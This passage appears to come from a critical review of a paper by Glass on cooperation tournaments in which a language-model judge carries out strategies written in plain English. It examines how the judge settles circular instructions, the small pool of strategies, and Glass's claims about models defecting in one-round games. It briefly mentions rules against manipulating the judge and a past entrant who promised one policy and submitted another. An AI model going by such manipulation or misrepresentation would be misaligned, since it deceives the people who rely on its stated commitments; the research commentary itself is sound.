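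Glass acknowledges that logic alone doesn't require this decision, but defends it as what the author probably intended, since someone who writes "I will treat you as you would treat me" presumably wants two such players to cooperate. That is a reasonable way to read a promise between people, but it means that part of the cooperation comes from how the judge interprets vague instructions. If the judge had decided that two Mirrors take from each other, Mirror and Universalizability would also have taken from each other. With all other decisions unchanged, Mirror would have scored 53.5 and dropped from first place to fifth.

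The other two models also let Mirrors share, so this tendency isn't unique to Opus. But two people who relied on it would be depending on how current language models happen to behave. They could avoid this by stating in the strategy what to do if the answer is circular.

Because of the judge, Mirror loses nothing against a defector, unlike a grounded fair bot, so in a population of defectors it does exactly as well as they do. The update rule, unlike replicator dynamics, also gives every strategy on the list some share at each step. Conditional strategies can therefore always enter a population of defectors, as long as someone has put them on the list.

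That list has only nine strategies, seven of them conditional. The paper's single author analyses strategies from the project's tournaments and from AI models. Glass states that a strategy's success depends on the pool, because for any strategy there could be another that recognises it and treats it badly. A larger pool with several kinds of defector would be a harder test, especially if some were designed to look cooperative.

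The rules forbid secret handshakes, and a manual review rejects clear attempts to manipulate the judge. Players also can't promise one thing in their text and do another, because the same judge reads the promise and carries it out. Before the 2013 tournament, which gave players more freedom, one entrant announced a program that would cooperate only with players who would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. According to a later comment, the submitted program defected against those players.

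The judge follows instructions that someone else wrote and never decides what would earn it the most. It chose "take" in all nine of Selfish's decisions and chose "share" just as readily in Generous's. This is another reason for caution about Glass's suggestion that the results bear on language models' tendency to defect in one-round games, and that models which defect against an unreadable opponent might cooperate with a readable one. To find out whether models would choose conditional cooperation, an experimenter would have to let them write the strategies and reward them for the results.

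Disputes also waste more than they need to because players can choose between only two actions. In an earlier pilot, the judge divided the 60 units by number. In *Round 4*, for example, Anti-exploiter kept all 60 when it met a strategy called "tiger". Glass estimates that if players could again give partial shares, a dispute like the one between Chivalry and Cooperation coalition would waste less than a tenth as much.

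Softmax's *Ledger*, a tournament for players controlled by language models, shows each player its opponent's past moves but not the opponent's prompt. Eight players keep the same public names for 14 rounds and meet each opponent twice, playing a prisoner's dilemma about half the time. A player can therefore build or lose a reputation, but in the first round it can't show its opponent how it will respond to cooperation.
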